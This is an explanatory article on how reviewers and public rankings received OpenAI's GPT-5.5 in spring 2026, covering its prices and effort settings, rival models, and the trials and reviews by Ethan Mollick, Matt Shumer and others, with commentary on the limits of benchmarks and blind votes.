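# How GPT-5.5 was received by reviewers and ranked on leaderboards in 2026

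## What was GPT-5.5, and which rivals was it compared with?

GPT-5.5 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and computer code. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 23 April 2026. Reviewers' verdicts ranged from "a big deal" to good but not groundbreaking, and it came first on several public rankings, sometimes by less than the measurement error. How much to trust those verdicts depends partly on what OpenAI was selling under the name, what alternatives customers had that spring, and how the judges evaluated the model.

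OpenAI first released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and users of Codex, its AI agent for programming. Developers who wanted to build the model into their own software had to wait for the API, the interface that lets other programs use it. OpenAI explained in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), that API customers needed different safeguards. The delay lasted one day, until OpenAI opened the API on 24 April, though The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* had treated it as meaningful for business customers. The model's codename was Spud, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*.

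According to The Next Web, GPT-5.5 was built on a new base model, the first that OpenAI had fully retrained since GPT-4.5. A base model comes from pre-training, a long and expensive first phase in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. Later phases teach it to follow instructions, use tools and reason. Every's *Vibe Check* (2026), a launch-day review from a media and software company, also said that GPT-5.5 came from a new pre-training run, whereas GPT-5.4 had shared its base with earlier GPT-5 models. OpenAI's launch post does not mention this, so the claim rests on the press and on reviewers whom OpenAI had briefed. Every argued that the new base mattered because it can change a model's whole character, while later training can make a model safer or more obedient. A new base does not guarantee improvement, though, and Every still found the prose bland at times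 and the model weak in Ruby, a programming language.

OpenAI said GPT-5.5 improved most in coding, operating a computer, office work and early scientific research. It wrote that a user could give the model "a messy, multi-part task" and leave it to plan, use tools and check its own work. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.4's speed per token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and used significantly fewer tokens on the same Codex tasks. Because that speed is measured per token, a user who sets the model to reason for longer still waits longer. In the post's subtitle OpenAI promised "a new class of intelligence", but in the passage on cybersecurity it wrote of "an incremental but important step". Reviewers later had a similar disagreement about the size of the advance.

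### Versions, effort levels and prices

A token is a few characters long, roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies charge API customers one rate for input tokens (the instructions, documents and code that go in) and a higher rate for output tokens, which include the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. These were the standard prices in spring 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

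| Model | Input | Output |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $30 | $180 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompts under 200,000 tokens) | $2 | $12 |

GPT-5.5 thus cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. A job with 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output cost 80 cents on GPT-5.5, 40 cents on GPT-5.4, 75 cents on Opus 4.7 and $4.80 on GPT-5.5 Pro. According to *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's developer page for the model, the input rate doubled and the output rate rose by half once a prompt passed 272,000 tokens. Every reported OpenAI's response to concerns about the higher price, which was that customers should count the cost of a finished task, since better reasoning and fewer retries could lower it. This may well be true of hard tasks, but for a customer to break even, GPT-5.5 had to use about half as many tokens as GPT-5.4,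 and OpenAI's claim of "significantly fewer" tokens did not specify how many.

Comparing prices with Anthropic's is harder, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Anthropic warned in its launch post, *Claude Opus 4.7*, that the model's new tokenizer could split the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The price per token didn't change, so the same document could cost up to 35% more to read. Buyers would need to run the same job on both models to find out whether Opus 4.7's lower output price in the table makes it cheaper to use.

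Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, lower settings favour speed and use fewer tokens, while higher ones produce fuller reasoning and better answers. GPT-5.5 had five levels: none, low, medium (the default), high and xhigh (extra high). GPT-5.4 had defaulted to none, Every noted, so a developer who switched models without changing the setting was comparing a model that reasoned first with one that did not. OpenAI ran the evaluations in its launch post at xhigh, in a research environment whose output, it said, might differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Anthropic had just raised the default in Claude Code, its counterpart to Codex, to its own xhigh level, but the two companies' xhigh settings do not necessarily produce the same amount of reasoning.

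Despite its name and price, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. It uses a setting called parallel test-time compute, which runs extra computation side by side on a single question. Pro has three effort levels, with high as the default, and some requests take several minutes, according to OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.5 Pro*. In ChatGPT, only the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans included it. Subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan got only GPT-5.5, so they could learn little about their model from praise for GPT-5.5 Pro.

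### The rival models

The nearest comparison was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with computer vision, tool use enhancements*, 2026). GPT-5.5 replaced it at the top of OpenAI's range seven weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* had presented the older model as one for professional work, and as the company's first general-purpose model with a built-in ability to operate a computer. Much of OpenAI's pitch for GPT-5.5 was that it did these same things better.

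Most reviewers saw Claude Opus 4.7 as GPT-5.5's main rival. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made it generally available on 16 April (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice*, 2026), one week before GPT-5.5. Anthropic advertised it for similar uses, above all difficult software engineering that users could hand over without close supervision.

Google's competing model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the company described in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* as a smarter baseline for complex problem-solving. Google released it as a preview, a version people can use while the company continues to change it. On 19 February, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted in a post also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that it cost less than half as much as Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7's predecessor, for very similar benchmark scores. By late April it was two months old,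 the oldest model in the group, and still the cheapest.

A fourth model, Claude Mythos Preview, was in the background of all the comparisons, although almost nobody could use it. Anthropic described it as the company's most capable model to date but decided against general release because its abilities had increased so much, and the concern was hacking. Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) reported on 7 April that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Roughly 50 organisations had access in April, and Anthropic added about 150 in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

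The comparison table in OpenAI's launch post included Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but left out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said was more broadly capable than Opus 4.7. That was a fair choice for customers deciding what to buy, since Mythos Preview was not on general sale. "The best model" in a review from April 2026 therefore usually has to mean the best model on general sale.

### Why OpenAI seemed to be behind

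Many observers that spring, including OpenAI's own executives, thought the company had lost ground to Anthropic. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI could not let "side quests" distract it. The Wall Street Journal obtained the remarks and reported them on 16 March, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, Anthropic had built a dominant position among businesses and developers, largely through Claude Code and an office product named Cowork, while OpenAI worked on the video generator Sora, a web browser, a hardware device and shopping features.

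The revenue figures seemed to support this. Anthropic (2026) announced on 6 April that its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI had just reported revenue of $2 billion a month (Constellation Research, *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month*, 2026), or about $24 billion a year.

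OpenAI disputed the comparison. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, reportedly wrote in an internal memo that generous accounting had inflated Anthropic's figure by about $8 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026). By that count, Anthropic's figure was roughly $22 billion, slightly below OpenAI's, but it had still more than doubled in a little over three months. Five days after GPT-5.5 came out, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed another Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business sales.

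These facts about customers and money are weak evidence about the models themselves. A company can lose business because its rival has a better coding product or a more focused sales effort, even when their models are close. According to Every, OpenAI had already made a strong case with GPT-5.4 that it was competitive again, and Quartz cited Simo's figure of more than two million weekly Codex users, about four times the number in January. Still, the commercial story shaped what people asked of GPT-5.5. Many reviewers wanted to know whether it would win back programmers and office workers who had switched to Claude, which is harder to establish than whether it improved on GPT-5.4.

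### Trials, benchmarks and votes

Some people judged GPT-5.5 by trying it on their own work. In its launch post, OpenAI described one such test by Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every. Shipper had spent days on a fault in a newly launched app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of the system. He later restored the broken code and tried the models on it. GPT-5.5 produced the same kind of rewrite as the engineer, but GPT-5.4 did not. This kind of test uses a real problem with a known good answer, and a programmer can judge things that no scoring rule covers, such as whether the fix makes sense for the rest of the system. But Shipper tested only one problem, and he knew which model he was using. He made GPT-5.5 his main model, while his colleague Mike Taylor kept Opus 4.7 for daily use and another colleague, Kieran Klaassen, had mixed feelings about GPT-5.5 for product work.

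Most reviewers also used a harness, such as Codex or Claude Code, which is software that gives a model tools like a file editor or a browser and lets it act in several steps. Someone who prefers GPT-5.5 in Codex to Opus 4.7 in Claude Code may be responding to the model or to the harness, and can't easily tell which. Even testing both models in the same harness can favour one of them. Anthropic, for example, advised customers to retune their harnesses for Opus 4.7 because it took instructions more literally than earlier Claude models.

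A benchmark removes much of this looseness because it is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model answers the same questions, and anyone with the tasks and the same set-up can repeat the test and estimate the error. But a benchmark doesn't measure performance on work unlike its tasks, and its scoring rule may reward the wrong thing. For example, HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, awards points for each desirable item in an answer, which gives long answers more chances to score. OpenAI reported in the system card that, of five OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 wrote the longest answers and had the highest raw score, 64.2. After OpenAI corrected for length, GPT-5.1 fell to 50.9, the lowest of the five.

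The remaining method is a blind vote, which the website Arena, formerly LMArena, runs on a large scale. A visitor types a question, sees two answers without the models' names, and picks the better one. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty from affecting the vote, and thousands of voters ask a wider range of questions than any single reviewer could think up. The votes measure preference, and voters seldom check whether an answer is correct. A brief comparison on a web page is also weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long programming job unattended.

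Early access also complicates reviewers' trials. OpenAI let nearly 200 partners use GPT-5.5 before release and collected their feedback, and Anthropic did much the same with Opus 4.7. Reviewers get days or weeks of use before launch day, when most readers are looking for a verdict, but they depend on the company for the next invitation. The company also chooses which testers to quote, so the quotations in a launch post deserve less trust than a full review. OpenAI's launch post included praise from Shipper, whose firm, Every, published its review the same day, and from Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI trained the model. Early access does not make a review worthless, and Every's included plenty of complaints, among them that GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.7 on slide presentations and ambitious prototypes.

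## Why did Ethan Mollick call GPT-5.5 a big deal?

Ethan Mollick, another reviewer with early access, studies AI and start-ups at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing. On the day of the release, Mollick (2026), in *Sign of the future*, called GPT-5.5 "a big deal" for three reasons. It indicated that AI was still improving rapidly, and it was "just plain good". He wrote that it also mattered because the frontier of AI ability was still jagged despite this progress, meaning that the model did some difficult things very well and some apparently easier things badly.

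The last of these sounds more like a reservation than a reason. Mollick seems to mean that users still have to find out where even a model this capable fails. He returned to the point at the end of the review, writing that the jagged frontier was still there but "much further out than it used to be".

### Models, apps and harnesses

Mollick divides AI into models, apps and harnesses. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are models. An app is the product through which people use a model, such as the ChatGPT website or Codex. A harness is the tools and their connection to the model, so in his scheme Codex is an app that contains a harness. He had explained this division two months earlier in *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, where he wrote that using AI had until recently meant chatting with a chatbot, but people could now hand it whole tasks, and how well it did them no longer depended only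 on the model.

Mollick thought OpenAI had made progress in all three areas, and he devoted much of his review to a new image generator, which he counted among the tools. He gave it his long-running "otter test", which asks for a picture of an otter using wifi on a plane. This time he also asked for the first page of an academic paper about the test and an art gallery of otters in the styles of eight painters, with readable labels. He said these pictures would have been impossible a few months before.

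That may be true, but the image generator is a separate model from GPT-5.5. Mollick was therefore calling several OpenAI products together a "big deal", and a company that connected GPT-5.5 to its own software would get only part of what impressed him.

### The harbour town

Mollick wrote that each new generation of AI is harder to demonstrate quickly, because old weaknesses, such as arithmetic or counting the letters in a word, have largely disappeared. For a simple illustration he chose coding, which he considers what AI does best. He gave a range of models the same prompt, asking for a beautiful, procedurally generated 3D simulation of a harbour town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD, with some user control. In procedural generation, a program builds the scenery from rules.

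The oldest model Mollick named was o3, which OpenAI had released a year and a week earlier. (He called it OpenAI's first reasoning model, but o1 came out in 2024.) He also named GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6, which he considered the best model whose weights anyone can download. He judged GPT-5.5 Pro's simulation better in every respect and said it was the only one that modelled a town evolving, while the others just replaced the buildings with new ones as time passed. GPT-5.5 Pro took 20 minutes, about 40% less than the 33 minutes GPT-5.4 Pro took.

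The prompt is a better test than it looks because it asks for "evolution" without explaining what that involves. A model can satisfy it by replacing huts with towers on a timer. Producing a town that actually develops takes more work and is probably closer to what most people would want.

The result is still weak evidence about GPT-5.5. It comes from the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro, and Mollick didn't report how the ordinary version did. He also reported only one attempt by each model. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so on a second try GPT-5.4 Pro might have produced an evolving town, or GPT-5.5 Pro might have failed to. The time saved is easier to interpret, but it also comes from one run of each model, and waiting times can depend on how busy a company's servers are.

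Mollick put every answer in an online gallery, where readers can play with the simulations and decide whether they agree with him. This makes his review easier to check than most launch-day reviews.

### The crowdfunding paper

Mollick's next test was closer to his own job. In the early 2010s he did a lot of research on crowdfunding, in which projects raise money from many small backers online. He still had hundreds of anonymised data files from this research that he had put off writing up for a decade, including spreadsheets, Word documents and files from the statistics program Stata.

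Mollick asked GPT-5.5, running in Codex, to help sort out the data, come up with a new and interesting hypothesis, test it in sophisticated ways, and write a formatted academic paper with a literature review. He then asked GPT-5.5 Pro to comment on the paper and gave those comments to Codex. The process took four prompts, and he didn't write or edit any of the paper himself.

Mollick found no obvious errors. He wrote that the literature review was "all real", and so were the statistics. Language models have a history of inventing both. His criticisms were the kind an academic might make of a colleague's work. He thought the hypothesis was not that interesting, and he had standard concerns about causation, although the model had used very sophisticated statistical methods to try to address them. To take an invented example, campaigns with polished videos might raise more money, but experienced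 founders may make better videos and also run better campaigns in other ways. Statistical methods can reduce this problem but often can't remove it from data that didn't come from an experiment.

Overall, Mollick said he would have been very happy with the paper as the outcome of a second-year PhD project. That is high praise for early work, since the second-year paper in American doctoral programmes is usually an early attempt at independent research, well before the dissertation. Later in the review he called it "a near PhD-quality paper", which is vaguer and more generous. One reader greatly overstated the result in a comment under the review, concluding that Mollick had shown that AI could replicate Wharton's credential in an afternoon. A doctorate takes years and depends heavily on finding a question worth answering, which Mollick considered the paper's weakest point.

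Even so, this is the most convincing trial in the review. Mollick knew the field and the data well enough to spot a bad analysis, and he had never written a paper from these files that the model could have copied. The trial also required a lot of tedious sorting of old research data before the analysis could begin.

But Mollick didn't report giving the same files to GPT-5.4, and Codex had been improving too. The older model might have produced a similar paper. If so, the trial would be good evidence about AI in the spring of 2026 but weak evidence about what GPT-5.5 added.

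### The roleplaying game and its prose

Mollick also asked Codex to create a new tabletop roleplaying game like Dungeons & Dragons, with an original fantasy world and all the rules and tables needed to play. He told it to simulate players trying the game and revise the rules based on the results. This one request produced an attractive 101-page PDF with illustrations from the image generator. He found the setting interesting and novel. The rules, which drew on existing games and added some unusual elements, appeared to make sense.

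Mollick was right to put "playtested" in quotation marks in his summary, because the players were simulated and he did not mention any human trying the game. Rules that look sensible on the page can fail once real players discover a combination that wins every fight.

Mollick saw the unevenness of AI's abilities most clearly in the prose. He wrote that every generation of AI models has struggled with long-form fiction, and he found the familiar faults here. The text relied too much on the uncanny and was full of complicated ideas that never quite led to anything satisfying. The characters all spoke in the same clipped tone, and one of the names was "Mara", which frequent readers of AI fiction will recognise. He also objected to strange metaphors, such as "weather and architecture are the same argument at different speeds". He thought one such ornate sentence could be cool, but a whole book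 of them was exhausting.

GPT-5.5 apparently had more trouble giving two characters different voices than inventing a consistent set of rules and laying out a hundred illustrated pages, though most people would expect the voices to be easier.

### Where the "jagged frontier" came from

Mollick recalled in *The Shape of AI* in December 2025 that he and his co-authors coined the term in 2023 because AI's strengths and weaknesses didn't match human intuitions about difficulty. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner also traces the word to their study, and notes that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has helped popularise it.

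The study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), was a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. It first appeared as a working paper, and the peer-reviewed journal Organization Science published it only in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard's D^3, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023, or with the same GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it.

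About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and work through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this sort of work. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average and were 25.1% faster than those without it. Human graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

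The rest had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. Their spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the interview notes included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The right recommendation came from 84.5% of consultants working without AI, 70.6% of those using GPT-4, and 60% of those using GPT-4 with the prompting instruction. The instruction clearly did not help, but the gap between the two AI groups is only weakly significant, so it may not have done harm either.

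Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how well people worked with AI, whereas Mollick's review uses "jagged frontier" for what the model itself does well or badly. The experiment also can't show what share of tasks AI does badly, because the researchers deliberately looked for one. GPT-4 was three years old when GPT-5.5 came out, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for the newer model.

Graders who did not know the correct answer to the brand problem rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, including the ones that were wrong. This finding matters for Mollick's trials because an academic paper with a full literature review, or a polished 101-page rulebook, can impress a reader in the same way. Mollick's expertise gave him some protection when he read the crowdfunding paper, but most people who give GPT-5.5 a job because they can't do it themselves will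 have much less.

### One attempt, one judge

Mollick chose the tasks, wrote the prompts, knew which model he was using and judged the results himself. That is normal for a newsletter, and he did not present it as anything more formal. However, his earlier study had much stronger safeguards, such as having three people grade each answer to the shoe tasks.

The researchers later had design students with footwear experience grade the shoe ideas for creativity. The two AI groups still did better than the consultants without AI, but by 14% and 11.7%, compared with 33.9% and 29.9% in the original grading. The comparison isn't exact, because the original graders assessed quality across all 18 tasks and the design students assessed creativity in one. Another professor reading the crowdfunding paper, or a professional game designer reading the rulebook, might likewise have been quite a bit more or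 less pleased than Mollick was.

Testing a model on large projects like his can also miss simple mistakes it would make elsewhere. The reader who commented on Wharton's credential described a small test from earlier in the year, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away when the car is dirty. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. This reader counted only 6 passes in 29 runs across 12 AI systems. The test came before GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show how that model would do.

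Bias is a smaller worry. Mollick said that he takes no money from OpenAI or any other AI lab, and that OpenAI had not seen the post in advance. He relied on OpenAI for early access, but his complaints about the fiction and the hypothesis suggest he wasn't trying to please the company. He also apologised for any errors, as he didn't yet know all the details of the launch.

Mollick's trials seem to support his claim that GPT-5.5 was good, at least for long tasks in Codex. The harbour town trial also gives some support to his claim that rapid improvement was continuing, since he compared models from o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro and saw a clear difference. Later events supported that claim too, because by June Mollick (2026) was reporting in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that Claude Fable 5 beat basically every other public model he had used.

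Mollick also made a stronger claim, that gains "appear to be accelerating" and that the leaps grow with each release cycle. To show this, he would need to measure several successive leaps on the same scale, which his review doesn't do. His impression comes from years of testing these models, but it is hard for others to check.

### The missing comparison with Opus

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long reviews of new models, raised the further objection that he could not see any comparison with Claude Opus, on Mollick's tasks or others. He did find GPT-5.5 competitive with Anthropic's models again.

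Mowshowitz's objection matters less if Mollick meant by "a big deal" that AI is still improving quickly. The right comparison is then with older models, and the harbour town provides one. Mollick never wrote that GPT-5.5 was better than Opus 4.7. But the objection is serious for the many people who read reviews that week to decide which of the two to pay for.

The harbour-town gallery shows at most partly whether Mollick considered Opus 4.7 in his verdict. In his account of the test, he named only o3, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and he mentioned Opus 4.7 elsewhere only as an example of what a model is. He said that only GPT-5.5 Pro had produced an evolving town, so if Opus was in the gallery on launch day, it must have failed to do so. He did not say that it was there, however, and a later entry for Opus would not show that he had considered it, because the gallery changed after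 launch. He added the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 April, according to Blockchain.News' *DeepSeek V4 Pro Demo* (2026), and the gallery later grew to 20 models, according to PulseAugur's *AI Benchmark Tests 3D Simulation Generation of Evolving Harbor Town*.

Even a launch-day entry would have made for an uneven comparison, because GPT-5.5 Pro cost about seven times as much per output token as Opus 4.7. A win for Pro would also be weak evidence about the ordinary GPT-5.5. Mollick reported no rival's attempt at the crowdfunding paper or the roleplaying game, and the gallery has no bearing on either.

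Those attempts would have been useful because Every's reviewers had found GPT-5.5 behind Opus 4.7 on ambitious prototypes, a description that fits the harbour town fairly well. One tester quoted by Every had more confidence in the structure of GPT-5.5's written drafts but thought Opus could be better at punchy framing. Nobody can tell from these comments which model would have written the better paper or a rulebook that was less tiring to read.

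Kilo, which makes a coding tool, describes a simple way to compare models in its blog post *We Asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to Design 5 UIs*. Kilo gave both models the same five web-design prompts in the same harness, set both to high reasoning and started each task in an empty folder. Mollick could have run much the same test with his request for a roleplaying game, which was a single prompt.

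## Why did other reviewers call it good but not groundbreaking?

Several reviewers liked GPT-5.5 but were less excited than Mollick, mainly because older models were already good enough for most of their work. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur who also had early access, explained this most fully. In *My GPT-5.5 Review* (2026), he wrote that the model was "clearly better" but that he often couldn't feel the difference.

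Shumer had no complaints about GPT-5.5's software engineering. He cares less about whether a model can write a clever function than whether it can handle a whole job, which includes leaving unrelated code alone and detecting when a first attempt has failed. He thought GPT-5.5 was very good at this if he gave it a clear goal and a way to check the result. It also wrote code that was easier to read, which should make later changes easier.

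But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming, had already handled his ordinary requests well, and Claude Opus often had too. He compared this to writing product descriptions, which doesn't take a Hemingway.

Shumer also compared GPT-5.5 with two releases that had felt like bigger advances. GPT-5 changed his idea of what was possible, and GPT-5.3-Codex convinced him that a model could work on software alone for long periods. GPT-5.5 felt more like "the frontier getting filled in". By this standard, a release is groundbreaking when it lets him hand over a new kind of work, and most of what he gave GPT-5.5 was work he had already been handing over.

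### Where Shumer noticed a difference

GPT-5.5's improvement in security surprised Shumer most. In his tests, it found real vulnerabilities in codebases where earlier GPT models and Opus had missed them. He still thought GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version OpenAI had tuned for security work, was stronger when it had a suitable harness. He advised readers to name the kind of flaw they were worried about, or to ask the model to check one part of the system against a specific threat, instead of simply asking whether their code was secure.

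Shumer reasonably kept his examples vague to avoid exposing anyone's software, so readers don't know how many flaws the model found or how many false alarms it raised. He also didn't say whether GPT-5.5 missed any flaws that the older models had caught. Two equally good human reviewers will usually each find something the other overlooked, so a few new discoveries don't prove that GPT-5.5 was better at finding flaws, though they are a good reason to run it on code that other models have already checked.

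GPT-5.5's improvement in design depended on having an example to follow. Shumer said that OpenAI's earlier models built interfaces that worked but lacked taste. GPT-5.5 did much better when he gave it a finished design or asked it to extend an existing site, and he rated it fairly close to Opus at this, but still behind. It was only okay at inventing new interface elements without a picture to follow, so for new designs he had OpenAI's image generator, GPT-Image-2, draw the screen first and then had GPT-5.5 turn the picture into code. He found this too much trouble for adding a single button, and he kept Opus as his default for most frontend work (the parts of a program that users see).

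He also trusted GPT-5.5 more with phone and Mac apps, especially in Apple's programming language Swift, where small platform-specific details can easily break the code. He admitted that he had no dramatic example. He based his impression on repeated use, during which he found himself handing over whole tasks instead of small pieces.

Shumer found the medium and high effort settings more useful than before because they gave him excellent results with less waiting. He called the model "more Opusified" because Claude had always felt quicker and more fun to use. He didn't know whether the change came from the model, the harness or more efficient use of tokens.

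Shumer's harshest comments were about GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version. It sometimes answered within a few minutes when he had wanted it to think for longer, and it seemed less thorough than earlier Pro models. It often put each sentence on a separate line, and he found no prompt that reliably stopped this. Once, when he was drafting a document for somebody else, Pro included his private reasons for its framing. However, he dated his review 16 April, a week before the release, and he had reported the writing problem to OpenAI, so customers may not have received exactly the model he tested.

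### A polished GPT-5.4

A developer who writes the blog I Like Kill Nerds spent most of 24 April using GPT-5.5 in Codex and concluded: "It feels a lot like GPT-5.4." He was partly reacting to the build-up. For a month, people on X who claimed inside knowledge had been hinting at something enormous, and by launch day, he wrote, half of the AI internet expected a generational jump. He thought OpenAI had delivered a polished version of its previous model at a higher price. (He overstated the price rise, giving GPT-5.4's output rate as $5 per million tokens instead of $15, so a doubling became a sixfold increase.)

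He still chose to keep using GPT-5.5 instead of Opus 4.7. In Codex it inferred context he hadn't spelled out, and when he asked it to reorganise code, it tended to change only what needed changing. He complained that Opus had lately been trying to restructure half the file. He knew that "it just feels nicer" was not a rigorous argument, and he warned that new models seem magical for about two weeks before their faults appear. His post is therefore weak evidence for either of his conclusions, but it shows that someone can be disappointed by a release and still prefer it to the competition.

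The new base model bothered him more. If OpenAI had retrained its base from scratch and the result felt like a better-finished GPT-5.4, he thought either OpenAI might have released an early version of something it would later scale up, or the easy gains from more data and computing power might have run out. He leaned towards the first, more hopeful explanation, though one day of programming can't settle which is right. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also leaned towards it. The AI Daily Brief's *What I Learned Testing GPT-5.5* (2026) quoted him as calling the model "a beginning point" in many ways.

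According to The AI Daily Brief, Allie K. Miller, who advises businesses on AI, wrote on X that people might not notice the difference unless they were deep in code or scientific research. TechRadar's *'We love you, and we want you to win'* described GPT-5.5 as an attempt to smooth out the experience of using ChatGPT rather than reinvent it. Mowshowitz called it "like GPT-5.4, only more so" in *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions*, although he thought the improvement was enough to make OpenAI competitive again.

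### Why a gain can be hard to notice

Some invented numbers help illustrate Shumer's explanation. Suppose a programmer gives a model 100 jobs a month, 95 routine and five hard. The old and new models both complete all the routine jobs, but the old one completes one of the hard jobs and the new one completes four. The success rate on hard jobs rises from 20% to 80%, while the overall rate rises only from 96% to 99%. The programmer gets three more finished jobs a month, and may not credit the new model for them unless the old one has tried the same jobs and failed. A colleague who does only routine work would see no improvement, while a specialist who does only hard jobs would see a large one.

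Habit can hide the gain further, because people stop asking for what a model can't do. Someone who gave up on a kind of request in February may not try it again in April.

Improvements in reliability are also hard to notice. If a model gets four answers in 100 wrong and its successor gets two wrong, the error rate has halved. But a person who asks 20 questions a day will see less than one mistake a day on average from either model, and would need weeks of careful notes to tell them apart. The developer at I Like Kill Nerds, who had used GPT-5.5 for only a day, thought that fewer false statements might be its most valuable change if the improvement lasted through a few weeks of use.

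The pace of releases also made GPT-5.5 seem less of an advance, because regular users were comparing it with a model only seven weeks old. OpenAI favours iterative deployment, releasing improvements as they come instead of saving them up. *GPT-5.5 The System Card* argues that under this policy each release will feel only slightly better than the one before. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that Brockman conceded the releases were probably getting hard to tell apart. Progress was much easier to see in Mollick's harbour towns over the year between o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

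This makes Shumer's account plausible, but someone could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any disappointing release. People with easy tasks can't distinguish a model that has improved only on hard tasks from one that has barely improved. Telling them apart requires trying both the old and new models on hard tasks. Shumer did this in security tests, and Dan Shipper did it with a code rewrite that only the newer model managed. These are only a few cases, but they support the view that the gain was real.

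### Did the enthusiasts see something different?

Some of the disagreement could come from reviewers using different versions of the model, since Mollick's harbour town came from GPT-5.5 Pro. But access to Pro doesn't explain who was enthusiastic, because reviewers who used it disagreed too. The newsletter Forward Future called Pro "insane" and said it would work for 30, 60 or 90 minutes or more, whereas Shumer complained that it returned results too soon. They may have chosen different effort levels or given it jobs of different sizes, since Forward Future mentioned well-designed 60-page documents. Shumer may also have had an earlier build.

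The length of the task explains more of the disagreement. The AI Daily Brief collected several reports of very long jobs, including one from Peter Gostev, who had Codex work on a software migration for more than seven hours and said this had never happened before. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, dictated instructions for a training experiment and came back three days later to find it still going at 31 hours. People who ask ChatGPT short questions never see the model work this way. But a model can spend hours pursuing a bad idea, and the newsletter's one-line summaries don't report how either job turned out. Shumer had also given models long jobs, but these were apparently not new to him, since he credited GPT-5.3-Codex with making them practical.

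*The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose staff mostly relied on Opus, found GPT-5.5 "materially better at some tasks" than all other models. It described Opus 4.7, which came out the same month, as a small improvement and "not a step change". This suggests that people who did a lot of demanding programming, at least, could still notice differences between the leading models.

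However, the enthusiasts and the cooler reviewers often agreed on the details. Forward Future rated GPT-5.5 above Opus for backend work, the parts of a program that users don't see, and below it for frontend design. Shumer divided work between the two models in a similar way. Both reviewers were also happy with medium and high effort for much of their work. Forward Future praised Pro by saying its reviewer couldn't "come up with hard enough problems to give it". Shumer had much the same difficulty with ordinary engineering, but for him it was the reason the upgrade felt small.

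A tester who has run out of hard problems can't tell how much better a new model is, so Every wrote a harder test, the Senior Engineer Benchmark, in which a model must rewrite a badly made codebase as a senior engineer would. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 62.5 on its best run, the highest score of any model Every had tried. A best run makes a model look better than an average of several runs would, but a test this hard can at least separate models that all succeed at routine work.

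Even the praise for its coding style depended on the job. Shipper, who had a broken system that needed rebuilding, liked GPT-5.5's willingness to delete files and start again. The developer at I Like Kill Nerds wanted limited changes to working code and liked that it left his code alone.

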